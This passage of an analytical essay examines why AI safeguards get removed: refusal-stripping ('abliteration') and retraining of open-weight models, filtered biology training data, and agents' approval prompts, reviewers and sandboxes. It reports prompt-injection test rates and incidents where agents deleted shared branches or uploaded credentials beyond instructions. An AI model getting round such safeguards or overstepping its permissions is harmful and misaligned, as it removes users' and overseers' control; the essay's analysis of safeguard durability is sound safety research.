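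*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that dangerous and harmless biology share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. Keyword lists therefore can't separate them reliably. A student's question about how a virus spreads may look much like the first question of someone who means harm. The student has a good reason to want a less cautious model, but a model that answers the student freely will probably answer the other person too.

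*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes labelling hazardous sentences in the training text instead of deleting them, so that a model can learn the subject and still recognise what to refuse. This could work well for a hosted model, but somebody could remove the refusals from an open-weight model, which would presumably still contain the dangerous knowledge.

### Why refusals go and filtered data stays

The methods 10a Labs tracked all target refusals trained into a model's weights, and someone who uses them only to get erotic fiction usually weakens the refusals about weapons too. Lin and colleagues didn't test biology separately, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

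A model trained on data that excludes dangerous biology may try to answer questions about it once its refusals are removed, but it will know little about the subject. Somebody would have to teach it the missing material, and people who want erotic fiction have no reason to do that. Even users of Stable Diffusion 2.0, who wanted what its developer had left out, mostly seem to have stayed with an older model.

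### *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough test of filtering a language model's training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got unfiltered text. For the others, a program first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The stricter filter dropped every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version used the same rule at first, but in the last stage of training, a second program checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

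To avoid handling real weapons information, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer gave 46% correct, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which a model couldn't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores in unrelated subjects.

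O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on the kind of text they had filtered out. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training withstood. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result less favourably, as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance.

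Further training on Wikipedia articles did not change what the filtered models knew about dangerous biology, but it quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added after training. Hobbyists mostly retrain models for reasons unrelated to weapons, so they could accidentally restore a dangerous ability in a model that relies on that kind of safeguard.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that 10,000 steps is enough, since computing is cheap, but they expect suitable text to be harder to get. The harmless question set and its documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should take more expertise to assemble. Nobody knows how good that material would have to be.

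The best-known weakness of filtering is that users can supply the information a model never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a summary of a relevant paper along with each question, the filtered models also answered well. A search tool could supply the same text. A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes harmful subjects internally, helped, but no combination of defences resisted every attack they tried. The researchers point out that a person who can find a document with a search tool could also read it without the model. That is reassuring about simple facts, but less so about a capable model that could explain a difficult paper to a novice.

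Filtering training data is also a poor way to change how a model behaves. Removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, while a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. Developers therefore can't rely on filtering for many of the restrictions that users complain about.

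### Later tests on language models

OpenAI's gpt-oss is a less encouraging example of data filtering. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the model's training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The remaining half of the datasets may have been enough for the model to learn from. Casper and colleagues think the success of filtering may depend on such details, which developers often leave out of their documentation.

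OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk in biology and cybersecurity even after the company trained it for misuse. Open models have improved a great deal since then, so this is little reassurance about newer ones.

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that filtering could work better in larger models. Both used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no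 noticeable loss in other subjects.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and, at regular intervals during training, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of them. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 20 times as much retraining as one with filtering alone to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. A model about a tenth of that size needed only three times as much.

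Twenty times as much retraining can still be a small amount. The billion-parameter model caught up after about two million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because *Deep Ignorance* used larger models and tested whether they could answer questions, which is harder than predicting text. The difference is still a good reason not to treat 300 million as a general estimate of how much retraining filtering can withstand.

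Glarou and Jaggi's method also damaged the model's knowledge of biology more than its general knowledge. If a developer used it to remove dangerous biology and it weakened ordinary biology too, students and doctors would have a reason to want the change undone. Filtering that removes too much could therefore create demand for stripping out this safeguard, which few users have wanted so far.

### Models of genes and proteins

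Researchers also use specialised models of DNA and proteins, which developers typically release with open weights. These models are easier to retrain than leading language models because they are smaller. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

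Maiwald and colleagues trained their own protein models, some with viral proteins in the data and some without. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but had little effect on other tasks, and the difference grew with model size. However, a modest amount of retraining on the removed data restored most of the lost performance. They conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. They withheld their models, their filtered data and the code they used for retraining.

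Researchers, including a team that retrained Evo 2, have tried to restore data excluded from biology models. The censuses of uncensored models cover language models, so they can't show whether hobbyists have tried the same thing. A search for retrained biology models would help test whether low demand explains why data filtering survives. In a large language model, filtering could survive because few people want the data back or because restoring it is difficult. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the biology models, so if hobbyists have left those alone too, low demand is probably the reason.

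### A single determined actor

Low average demand is not very reassuring when one person could cause a disaster, because a census of thousands of users may miss that person. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, makes a related point that a cyberattacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to guard against every possible attack. An NPR story published by WNYC mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing. The claim wasn't about biology and may have been a boast, but one such person would hardly affect any measure of average demand.

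This objection is strongest against trained refusals. An attacker doesn't have to remove them, because hobbyists have already done so for other reasons and published the modified models. Demand for erotic fiction can therefore make a model more useful to a terrorist, even if no other user wants help with weapons.

Filtering the training data removes that shortcut. The attacker would have to find suitable text and retrain the model, or use a capable model whose developer hadn't filtered the data. This would hinder a novice much more than a well-funded group, and a safeguard that stops a lone amateur could still be nearly useless against a state laboratory. Zhang recommends that developers specify which attackers they have in mind, including the attackers' technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

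Information is only part of what an attacker would need, and O'Brien and colleagues and Maiwald and colleagues caution that their tests don't measure the ability to cause harm. Still, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A small chance of a very large harm can justify a safeguard even if almost nobody would misuse the model.

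Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the retraining sufficiently burdensome. But only one person has to do it if they then publish the resulting model. Low demand would not stop that person, but it might slow the model's spread, since redistributors who respond to requests would have little reason to copy it.

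## AI agents: approval prompts and other interruptions

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it do things such as run commands, edit files and send messages. Claude Code and Cursor are agents for programmers, and OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run as a personal assistant. As a safeguard, an agent program can ask the user for permission before the agent acts. Users may see these prompts dozens of times a day, whereas few people ever see a refusal about biological weapons. Many users turn the prompts off, and by August 2026 all three programs had stopped asking most new users about routine actions by default.

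### Safeguards in the program and in the model

An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is complete. Because every action goes through the program, the program can ask the user first, keep the agent out of certain folders, cut off its internet access or log what it does. As with Stable Diffusion's image filter, users can usually turn these safeguards off in the settings. The model has safeguards of its own. It may refuse a request, stop to ask what the user meant, or ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

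Turning off approval prompts doesn't change the model, so the remaining protection depends on which model the agent uses. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 ways of planting malicious instructions in material an agent would read. With prompts off and no other check, 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models and 19% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the test left out the safeguards in each company's browser extensions.

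Refusals are a poor substitute for approval prompts, because agents can do a lot of damage while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents inside the company in which one agent deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub credentials to an internal cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database. The engineers presumably hadn't asked for anything a model should refuse.

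### What users choose

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked before changing a file or running most commands, but users could tell it to stop asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 did this. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

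The increase doesn't prove that each user became twice as trusting. People who distrust agents may give up before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting ones in the experienced group. Some of the increase may also come from users who wanted fewer prompts from the start but took a while to change the settings.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but someone who has turned off the prompts has few other ways to correct a mistake. About 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, so not all of them are signs of vigilance.

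By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt. Anthropic says almost all of these users had rules broad enough to allow practically any command. About 62% of users had turned the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

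Users approved 97% of the individual actions they were still asked about, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them. People seem willing to check what an agent is doing when the question matters and their answer can change the result, but they dislike approving one routine command after another.

For other agents, most of the public evidence is complaints. Some users of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, found that it kept asking for permission after they chose the "always proceed" setting. In the forum thread *Auto execution set to “always proceed” does not behave as expected*, one user accepted that Google had reason to be cautious but asked it to rename the setting or add "a truly unrestricted YOLO option". (YOLO, "you only live once", is the usual nickname for running an agent without prompts.) Another participant posted a patch. The user who posted *Any horizon for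 the always run/always accept bug fix?* had installed extensions that accepted the prompts automatically, but updates to Antigravity kept breaking them.

A few forum threads can't show how common such complaints are, and there seems to be no independent survey of developers to compare with Anthropic's figures. Anthropic also benefits when people let its agents run for longer.

### Whether people read the prompts

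The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe and a careful person might have approved nearly all of them too. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's automatic reviewer blocks only about 4% of the actions it checks.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a person had approved. It allowed only six that a person had rejected.

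The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so the experiment probably understates how carefully people read prompts at work. But low stakes don't explain the decline well, because the stakes were just as low at the start of a session. The prompts seem to become less useful the more often they appear. If so, a user who turns them off after the first hour loses less protection than one might expect.

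Records of real work support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. However, users had chosen their own settings, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

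### Automatic review

Claude Code's auto mode is Anthropic's alternative to both constant approval prompts and none at all. The agent can read files and edit those in its project without review. A second model approves or blocks most other actions based on the user's messages and the agent's commands. It isn't shown the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. If the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

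In early tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents at Anthropic. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. That is only about nine misses, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up some code without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history.

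Auto mode clearly adds protection for people who had turned off every prompt. While it is on, it also suspends users' broadest standing rules, so it reviews some commands that would have run unchecked. Someone who reads every prompt carefully could lose protection, and Anthropic warns that auto mode's reviewer does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. The figures on standing rules suggest that such careful readers are a minority. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass the permission checks entirely.

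Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, so that their administrators could review the change. Cursor had already made its own version, Auto-review, the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report that about 7% of chats in that mode are interrupted at least once, whereas some enterprise customers previously had roughly 40% of their agents' actions blocked. They don't report how many dangerous actions their reviewer misses, so it is hard to tell how much protection Cursor's users gave up for fewer interruptions.

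These defaults also make demand harder to measure. Before August, Claude Code users who wanted fewer prompts had to take steps to reduce them, but afterwards a new user could end up in auto mode without having any opinion about prompts.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, so there is less need to ask about each action. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* recommends sandboxing as a remedy for "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" without paying attention. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says the company considered more detailed lists of permitted commands but chose a sandbox. Commands inside it run automatically but can't use the network. By default, the agent in Zed, a code editor, can't write outside the project or use the network unless the user grants a request for more access.

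Sandboxing Claude Code reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal tests, according to an unofficial summary, *Claude Code sandboxing*. Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal (2026). Both figures measure convenience, not how much harm the sandboxes prevented.

A sandbox probably preserves more protection than an automatic reviewer when the agent's work fits inside the sandbox. The operating system enforces the limits, so they still hold when the model misunderstands its instructions. A reviewer has to judge each action and will sometimes get one wrong. But a sandbox can't distinguish a useful edit from a disastrous one in a folder where the agent may write, so an agent confined to a project could still delete a day's work.

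Much programming also requires network access, if only to install a package or share finished code, and every exception weakens the sandbox. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" for this reason. A simple sandbox can only allow or forbid network access, while an automatic reviewer can allow an upload to a company's private server and block the same upload to a public site.

Users object to sandboxes too. In *Sandbox mode makes using cursor annoying*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one reply acknowledged that the agent didn't always retry a blocked command properly after the user approved it, and suggested going back to the older system of pre-approved commands. Users may therefore switch off a sandbox that gets in the way too often, just as they switch off prompts.

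The best arrangement is probably a sandbox for routine work and an automatic reviewer for requests to go beyond it. Anthropic still recommended isolated environments when it launched auto mode (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, runs Cursor's agent without approval prompts by default, but only inside a sandbox. No published test seems to compare sandboxes and automatic reviewers on the same tasks.

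### OpenClaw

OpenClaw removed approval prompts without requiring a sandbox in their place. In January 2026, *Exec approvals*, part of OpenClaw's documentation, compared approvals to a "safety interlock" for agents that run commands on a real computer. At the time, the program refused by default to run a command that needed approval if the approval app wasn't available.

In April, OpenClaw version 2026.4.2 made running without approval prompts the default for commands on the user's own machine. The release notes list this among ordinary changes, not under "Breaking", the heading for changes that may disrupt existing setups. The entry gives no reason and, unlike many around it, has no issue number. The maintainers may have been responding to complaints, but no public request clearly led to the change. Later that month, they fixed a script check that still rejected some commands in no-prompt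 mode, treating the rejections as a bug.

The maintainers soon had some doubts about the no-prompt mode, which OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* calls "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use". They added an automatic reviewer that passes uncertain cases to a person, but left it off by default to preserve "operator choice". Users who never changed the settings therefore still had neither prompts nor a reviewer. The maintainers said they might make the reviewer the default for more users if it proved useful.

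An August version of OpenClaw let people choose between read-only, guarded, workspace and full access for each session. Full access is reserved for administrators and runs without prompts. Users can also approve a recurring job once instead of every time. But OpenClaw also lists at least a dozen changes that tighten approvals, such as requiring approval when the program can't determine what a command will do. The maintainers were evidently still putting a lot of work into approvals, although many of these changes don't help people who have turned prompts off.

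Other protections in OpenClaw stayed on. By default, strangers need the owner's approval before they can talk to the agent, according to the project's introduction. Two days before it dropped the prompts, OpenClaw announced that it would block add-ons in which its scanner found dangerous code, unless the user overrode the block. The August version also keeps more detailed records of what agents do.

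All of these are features of one program, and its maintainers can change any of them, so technical difficulty doesn't explain why they dropped the prompts and kept the rest. The reason may be how often each feature interrupts the owner. A busy agent can run commands all day, but an owner only occasionally approves a new contact or tries to install a suspicious add-on, and a log interrupts nobody. However, the checks on contacts and add-ons also protect owners from strangers, while commands come from the owner's own agent, which may seem more trustworthy than it is.

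ZeroClaw, another open-source agent, has a different default from OpenClaw's. It asks for approval before medium-risk actions and blocks high-risk ones unless the user changes its settings. It also has a documented mode without prompts, so its developers could satisfy people who want that mode without removing the protection for everyone else.

### Prompts and refusals

A single approval prompt is much less of an obstacle than a refusal. The user can click "approve" and carry on, whereas after a refusal they have to reword the request, find another model or give up. But Anthropic estimates that prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At five seconds each, a hundred prompts would take about eight minutes. They also break the user's concentration, and the agent may sit idle until somebody answers.

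Most users of newer models rarely see a refusal, and an occasional one is hardly worth the trouble of finding an abliterated model. A programmer who sees a hundred approval prompts a day has good reason to spend a few seconds turning them off. Demand for fewer prompts is therefore likely to be widespread, even if few people feel strongly about it. Refusals affect fewer people, but some of them care enough to build or download an altered model.

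Companies can also meet the demand for fewer approval prompts openly. When an agent deletes the wrong files, the harm usually falls first on the user and their employer, who chose to let it run, whereas a model that helps with fraud harms other people. This difference probably makes automatic approval much easier to sell, although an agent can also leak a client's data or damage a shared system.

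### Agents that run on open-weight models

The best usage data covers only Anthropic's models. OpenClaw works with both hosted and local models, but there are no published figures on how many of its users run an open-weight model or which permission settings they choose. Nobody knows how many people combine an abliterated model with a program that never asks for approval, which would remove safeguards from both.

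It is also unclear whether abliteration weakens other forms of caution that matter in an agent, such as ignoring planted instructions. How often a model stops to ask questions could matter as well. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. There are no comparable figures for open-weight models, but if they ask less often than Claude Code, their users would need approval prompts more. Trained refusals may not help much, since GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit tasks.

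People who run a local model can still have a hosted one check its commands, because OpenClaw lets them choose a separate model as the reviewer. This gives them some of the protection that Claude Code and Cursor provide by default, but it sends the commands to another company, so they lose some privacy.

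## What decides which safeguard goes first, and whether it can be forecast

People turned off agents' approval prompts because the prompts annoyed them, but they weakened refusals about biological weapons by accident while removing other refusals. Demand therefore can't be the whole explanation, and comparing all eight cases gives a better idea of when demand matters.

### The eight cases compared

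Stable Diffusion and biological weapons take two rows each in this table because each case involved two safeguards that fared very differently. "Unknown" means there is no usable published figure.

| Safeguard | Who wanted it gone | How often it got in their way | Cost of removal | Time to removal | Legal or commercial exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's image filter | People making sexual images; people with false alarms or too little memory | Unknown | Almost nothing | Days at most | Low at home | Users switched it off |
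| Stable Diffusion 2.0's filtered training data | People making nudes; artists | Unknown | Retraining; one group planned to spend $25,000 | Unknown; the developer loosened it after 13 days | Kickstarter closed a campaign | Most users kept an older model |
| Civitai's ban on models of real people | People who wanted pictures of real women, mostly celebrities | Unknown | Copying files to another site | About two months for a tenth of the models | High for the hub, low for anonymous uploaders | The models left Civitai; some copies moved |
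| Filters on role-play services | Role-players | Unknown | Building a replacement | About four months for Character.AI | High for the companies, low for volunteers | AI Dungeon relaxed its rules; Character.AI kept its filter |
| General refusals in language models | Writers, role-players, people who object on principle | Unknown outside tests | About a day of computing in 2023, minutes since late 2025 | Unknown for early models | Low | Thousands of altered models |
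| DeepSeek R1's political refusals | Perplexity; some users | Unknown | 40,000 training examples | About a month | Low outside China | Removed, but partly returned in a compressed copy |
| GLM-5.3's hacking refusals | Defenders, testers, criminals | Unknown | Minutes with a ready-made tool, if the hardware is available | About three days | Moderate for hubs and sellers | Removed, though they had blocked little |
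| Refusals about biological weapons | Almost nobody openly | Unknown, probably very rarely | Nothing extra | Same as general refusals | Potentially very high | Weakened by accident |
| Filtered biology data | Almost nobody openly | Unknown | Extensive retraining on text that is hard to get | No known removal by hobbyists in language models | Potentially very high | Mostly intact |
| Agents' approval prompts | Most regular users | Dozens of times a day | Seconds | Unknown; many users within their first 50 sessions | Low | Off or automated by default in three major programs |

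The column on how often each safeguard got in the way is nearly empty, which makes it hard to explain the order in which safeguards are removed by user demand. Only approval prompts have a decent estimate, and it comes from a company that sells the agent. Many tests measure the share of a researcher's questions that a model refuses, but nobody knows how often ordinary users ask such questions.

The times aren't strictly comparable either, because Stable Diffusion's is measured from the model's release and Civitai's from the ban.

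The three-day figure for GLM-5.3 comes from a commercial release. Z.ai published the weights about 28 August 2026, after a two-week delay to prepare safeguards. On Monday 31 August, a start-up called Abliteration launched a version with the refusals removed from the weights, according to SUN MEDIA's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The company aimed it at developers who found models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 too cautious for offensive security work and for testing agents.

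### Different measures of demand

Sexual content ranks first in some measures of demand and near the bottom in others. It made up 48% of the paid requests on Civitai. It is also the most common purpose declared by uploaders of uncensored language models, but only if several overlapping labels are combined. The largest single label is general uncensored content. Among published applications on GitHub, the most common are general chatbots, security tools and document processing, while sexual role-play and storytelling account for under 6%.

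Weighting projects by popularity makes the GitHub figure even lower. GitHub users can give a project a star. The 1,643 projects that 10a Labs found had more than 11,600 stars, or about seven each. The sexual projects averaged 3.7 stars, so they have about 3% of the total. But stars are public and often appear next to a programmer's real name, so people may well use an erotic chatbot without starring it.

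Subscription revenue suggests the opposite. Lin and colleagues mention a companion site built on uncensored models that reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Even if only one in ten paid, the site would take in about $28,000 a month. That is slightly more than the total of about $27,300 that Ghosh and colleagues counted for all of Civitai's bounties, adult or not, over more than 15 months. Subscriptions are probably a much larger market than one-off requests, and the companion part of that market is mostly sexual.

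These measures conflict because they count different people. One erotic chat site can serve thousands of customers and still count as one application, whereas a security consultant may write a new tool for each job. Paid use is the better guide to what most users want, but the number of builders may matter more for which safeguard somebody will bother to remove, because the removal only has to be done once.

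### Testing the four explanations

How hard a safeguard is to remove best explains how quickly people remove it. People turned off prompts and the image filter in moments. GLM-5.3's refusals, which a ready-made tool could suppress, lasted about three days. R1's political refusals lasted about a month because removing them required new training data, and the volunteers who built a replacement for Character.AI needed about four months. Hobbyists don't seem to have restored filtered biology data in a language model at all. However, removal times are known for only a handful of famous cases, so a safeguard that was easy to remove but everyone ignored would be unlikely to appear among them.

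OpenClaw's check on strangers, which rarely interrupts anyone, survived when the approval prompts didn't. Both were equally easy to remove, so effort can't explain the difference. Effort alone also can't explain why volunteers built Pygmalion, a replacement for Character.AI that took months to make and wrote worse than the original. Lin and colleagues recorded about three million downloads of its best-known version by July 2025, so it evidently had an audience, although some of those downloads were surely automatic.

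Tools explain the number of altered models better than demand does. Monthly output of newly uncensored language models nearly quadrupled after an automated tool appeared. Which models people alter also depends on what is available. In the 10a Labs survey, Chinese models made up 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025. Users' dislike of Chinese refusals can't have grown that much in 15 months. 10a Labs attributes the change to the wide use of Qwen, though some of the most productive uploaders still worked mostly on Western models. Size matters for similar reasons, since 41% of the repositories held models with three to eight billion parameters, which run on ordinary computers.

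Someone has to build the tools, though, and Hartford and the developer of the automated tool both objected to refusals on principle. Their objection is a kind of demand, but we can't use it to predict which subject's safeguards will be removed first.

Legal and commercial risk is most useful for explaining which safeguards survive. Abliteration sells its version of GLM-5.3 for work that most companies refuse to support, yet according to SUN MEDIA the model won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. AI Dungeon and Civitai also kept their restrictions on sexual material about children after loosening others. Material about self-harm is generally legal, but sellers have reason to be careful with it because parents have accused chatbots of encouraging their children to hurt themselves, as NPR mentions. Abliteration's founders may also find such material repugnant.

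American law did little to stop the sale. SUN MEDIA reports that the federal government's voluntary framework for checking new models doesn't cover open ones, and that no federal policy requires developers to build in specific safeguards. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, was alarmed that an American company could sell dangerous capabilities without any oversight. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) describes the business as useful to security teams but also as a new opportunity for misuse.

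Demand best explains which safeguard goes first when several are about equally easy to remove, as in OpenClaw, or when users accept something worse to avoid a restriction. It explains least about language-model refusals, where uncensored models became much more willing to write malware although few uploaders had asked for it. A forecast based on demand should therefore start with whether users can remove the unpopular safeguard without weakening the others.

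### A simple model of pressure

The demand explanation becomes easier to test when written as a formula:

pressure = users affected × blocked requests per user × value of each blocked request

"Value" here means what users lose compared with their next best option. If an older model works just as well, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did for many people, users lose little when a new restriction blocks them, so there is little pressure to remove it.

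The users don't each have to remove the safeguard. One person does the work, and everybody else copies the result for almost nothing. That person receives only a small part of the benefit to everyone else, in the form of money, thanks or reputation, but may also have reasons of their own, such as needing the altered model or enjoying the work. They will go ahead if:

own benefit + (share received × pressure) > cost of the work

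Legal risk counts as part of the cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has two safeguards. The first blocks 100,000 users 20 times each per month, or two million requests. The second blocks 50 users once each per month. If every request is worth the same, the pressure to remove the first is 40,000 times as great. At one cent per request, the first costs users $20,000 a month and the second costs them 50 cents.

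Suppose removing either safeguard takes $200 worth of somebody's time, and that person receives 1% of what users gain. For the common safeguard, that comes to $200 a month, so the work pays for itself in the first month. For the rare one, it comes to half a cent a month, so the work would take more than 3,000 years to pay off, and nobody would do it for other people's sake.

If the same edit removes both safeguards, however, they disappear on the same day, even though 100,000 users wanted one removed and only 50 the other. Demand from the larger group leads to the edit, and the smaller group benefits from it. This is roughly what has happened to refusals about biological weapons.

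Personal motives lead to a similar result. If one user in 10,000 would do the work for their own reasons, a group of 100,000 contains about ten such users and almost certainly contains at least one. A group of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of containing one. A tool that cuts the work from a day to a few minutes raises the odds for both groups, because many more people will spend a few minutes than a day.

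The assumption that every request has the same value is weakest for serious crime. The two pressures would be equal only if each of the 50 users valued a blocked request at $400. Somebody planning a large fraud could value it that highly, and might pay for all the work themselves. The model is therefore more useful for predicting what communities do than for deciding whether a rare danger is acceptable.

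It also can't yet produce actual figures. Developers of open-weight models don't see what people ask the models on their own computers, and a hosted service that counted its own refusals would miss users who had already left. A survey could ask a random sample of local users how often a refusal had stopped them in the past week and what they did next. Even rough results would be more useful than another count of uncensored models.

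### User innovation and game consoles

Eric von Hippel, an MIT economist who studies how people modify the products they use, argues that users innovate mainly because they need the result themselves. Schulz and Wagner (2008) cite his three conditions for a user community to manage without the manufacturer in *Outlaw Community Innovations*: some users must innovate, some must give their work away, and people must be able to produce the result cheaply for themselves.

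Communities that alter open-weight models meet all three conditions when suppressing refusals in a small model. They don't meet the last condition when the safeguard is filtered training data, because someone would have to find the missing material and pay for retraining. They also don't meet it for a model as large as R1, which hardly any hobbyist could run, so it makes sense that the best-known version of R1 without political refusals came from a company.

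Game consoles are an older example. Manufacturers lock them so that they run only approved software, and hackers have broken the locks on most of them. In 2007, Michael Steil argued at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference, that this happened because hobbyists wanted to run Linux or their own programs, known as homebrew. Pirates then used the same hacks to play copied games. Steil repeated the argument in *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010).

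His main evidence was the PlayStation 3. Sony released it in 2006 with an official way to install Linux, and nobody broke its protection for years, while the Xbox 360 lasted about 12 months and the Wii one month. Sony left the Linux option out of the slimmer model it began selling in September 2009, then removed it from older consoles in April 2010. That August, a company announced a device that broke the console's protection. Steil thought that if Sony had kept Linux, the PlayStation 3 might never have been hacked.

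A team of console hackers made a similar case that December. Their slides, *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), first give the PS3's time to hack as four years, then change it to 12 months by counting from when Sony closed the console to Linux. That matches the Xbox 360. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reports that the team gave the loss of Linux as its motive. ("OtherOS" was Sony's name for the option to run Linux.) The 12-month figure is weak evidence for a general theory because the team chose its starting point after it knew the result, and the figure covers only one console.

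There is also good evidence against the claim. The device that first broke the PlayStation 3's protection was a commercial product that let people play copied games, and Steil conceded that piracy seemed to have been a key motive. One reader doubted that anyone could have developed such a product in the four months after April. Steil also wrote that nobody had made any of the hacks on his list to run copied games, but the list gives piracy as the purpose of the PlayStation 2 hack. The list also leaves out a modification to the Xbox 360's disc drive that people used to play copied discs. A reader who defended Steil agreed that the drive hack had served piracy but considered it a separate matter.

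Schulz and Wagner provide a better test because they asked the users. In March and April 2005, they surveyed 2,256 visitors to two websites for people who modified the original Xbox. About 20% had written unauthorised code for it, and the rest used what others had made. Among those who wrote code, 57.8% said playing pirated games was an important reason for modifying the console, compared with 66.1% of those who didn't. The fun of hacking was an important reason for 78.1% and 63.4%, respectively.

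The differences go in the direction Steil's argument implies, but they are small. Most of the people who wrote code also wanted free games. On average, respondents owned about 53 games, only 13 of them originals. Nearly 95% had installed a homebrew media player that did far more than Microsoft's own software, so they wanted better features too. One of the two websites was devoted to Linux, which probably made piracy look less important than it was among owners of modified consoles generally. The survey also can't show what motivated the few people who first broke the lock.

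The claim is about half right. Hobbyists did much of the early work on several consoles, and pirates benefited from it, but piracy was often a motive from the start. As with a console lock, one safeguard on an AI model can protect against several things at once, and the people who remove it may care about only one of them.

The comparison also suggests that only a small share of users needs to be interested. According to bushing and colleagues, Nintendo had sold 73 million Wii consoles by the end of 2010, and about a million people used the team's program for running homebrew. That is about 1.4%, and only a tiny fraction of those people were hackers who developed the program.

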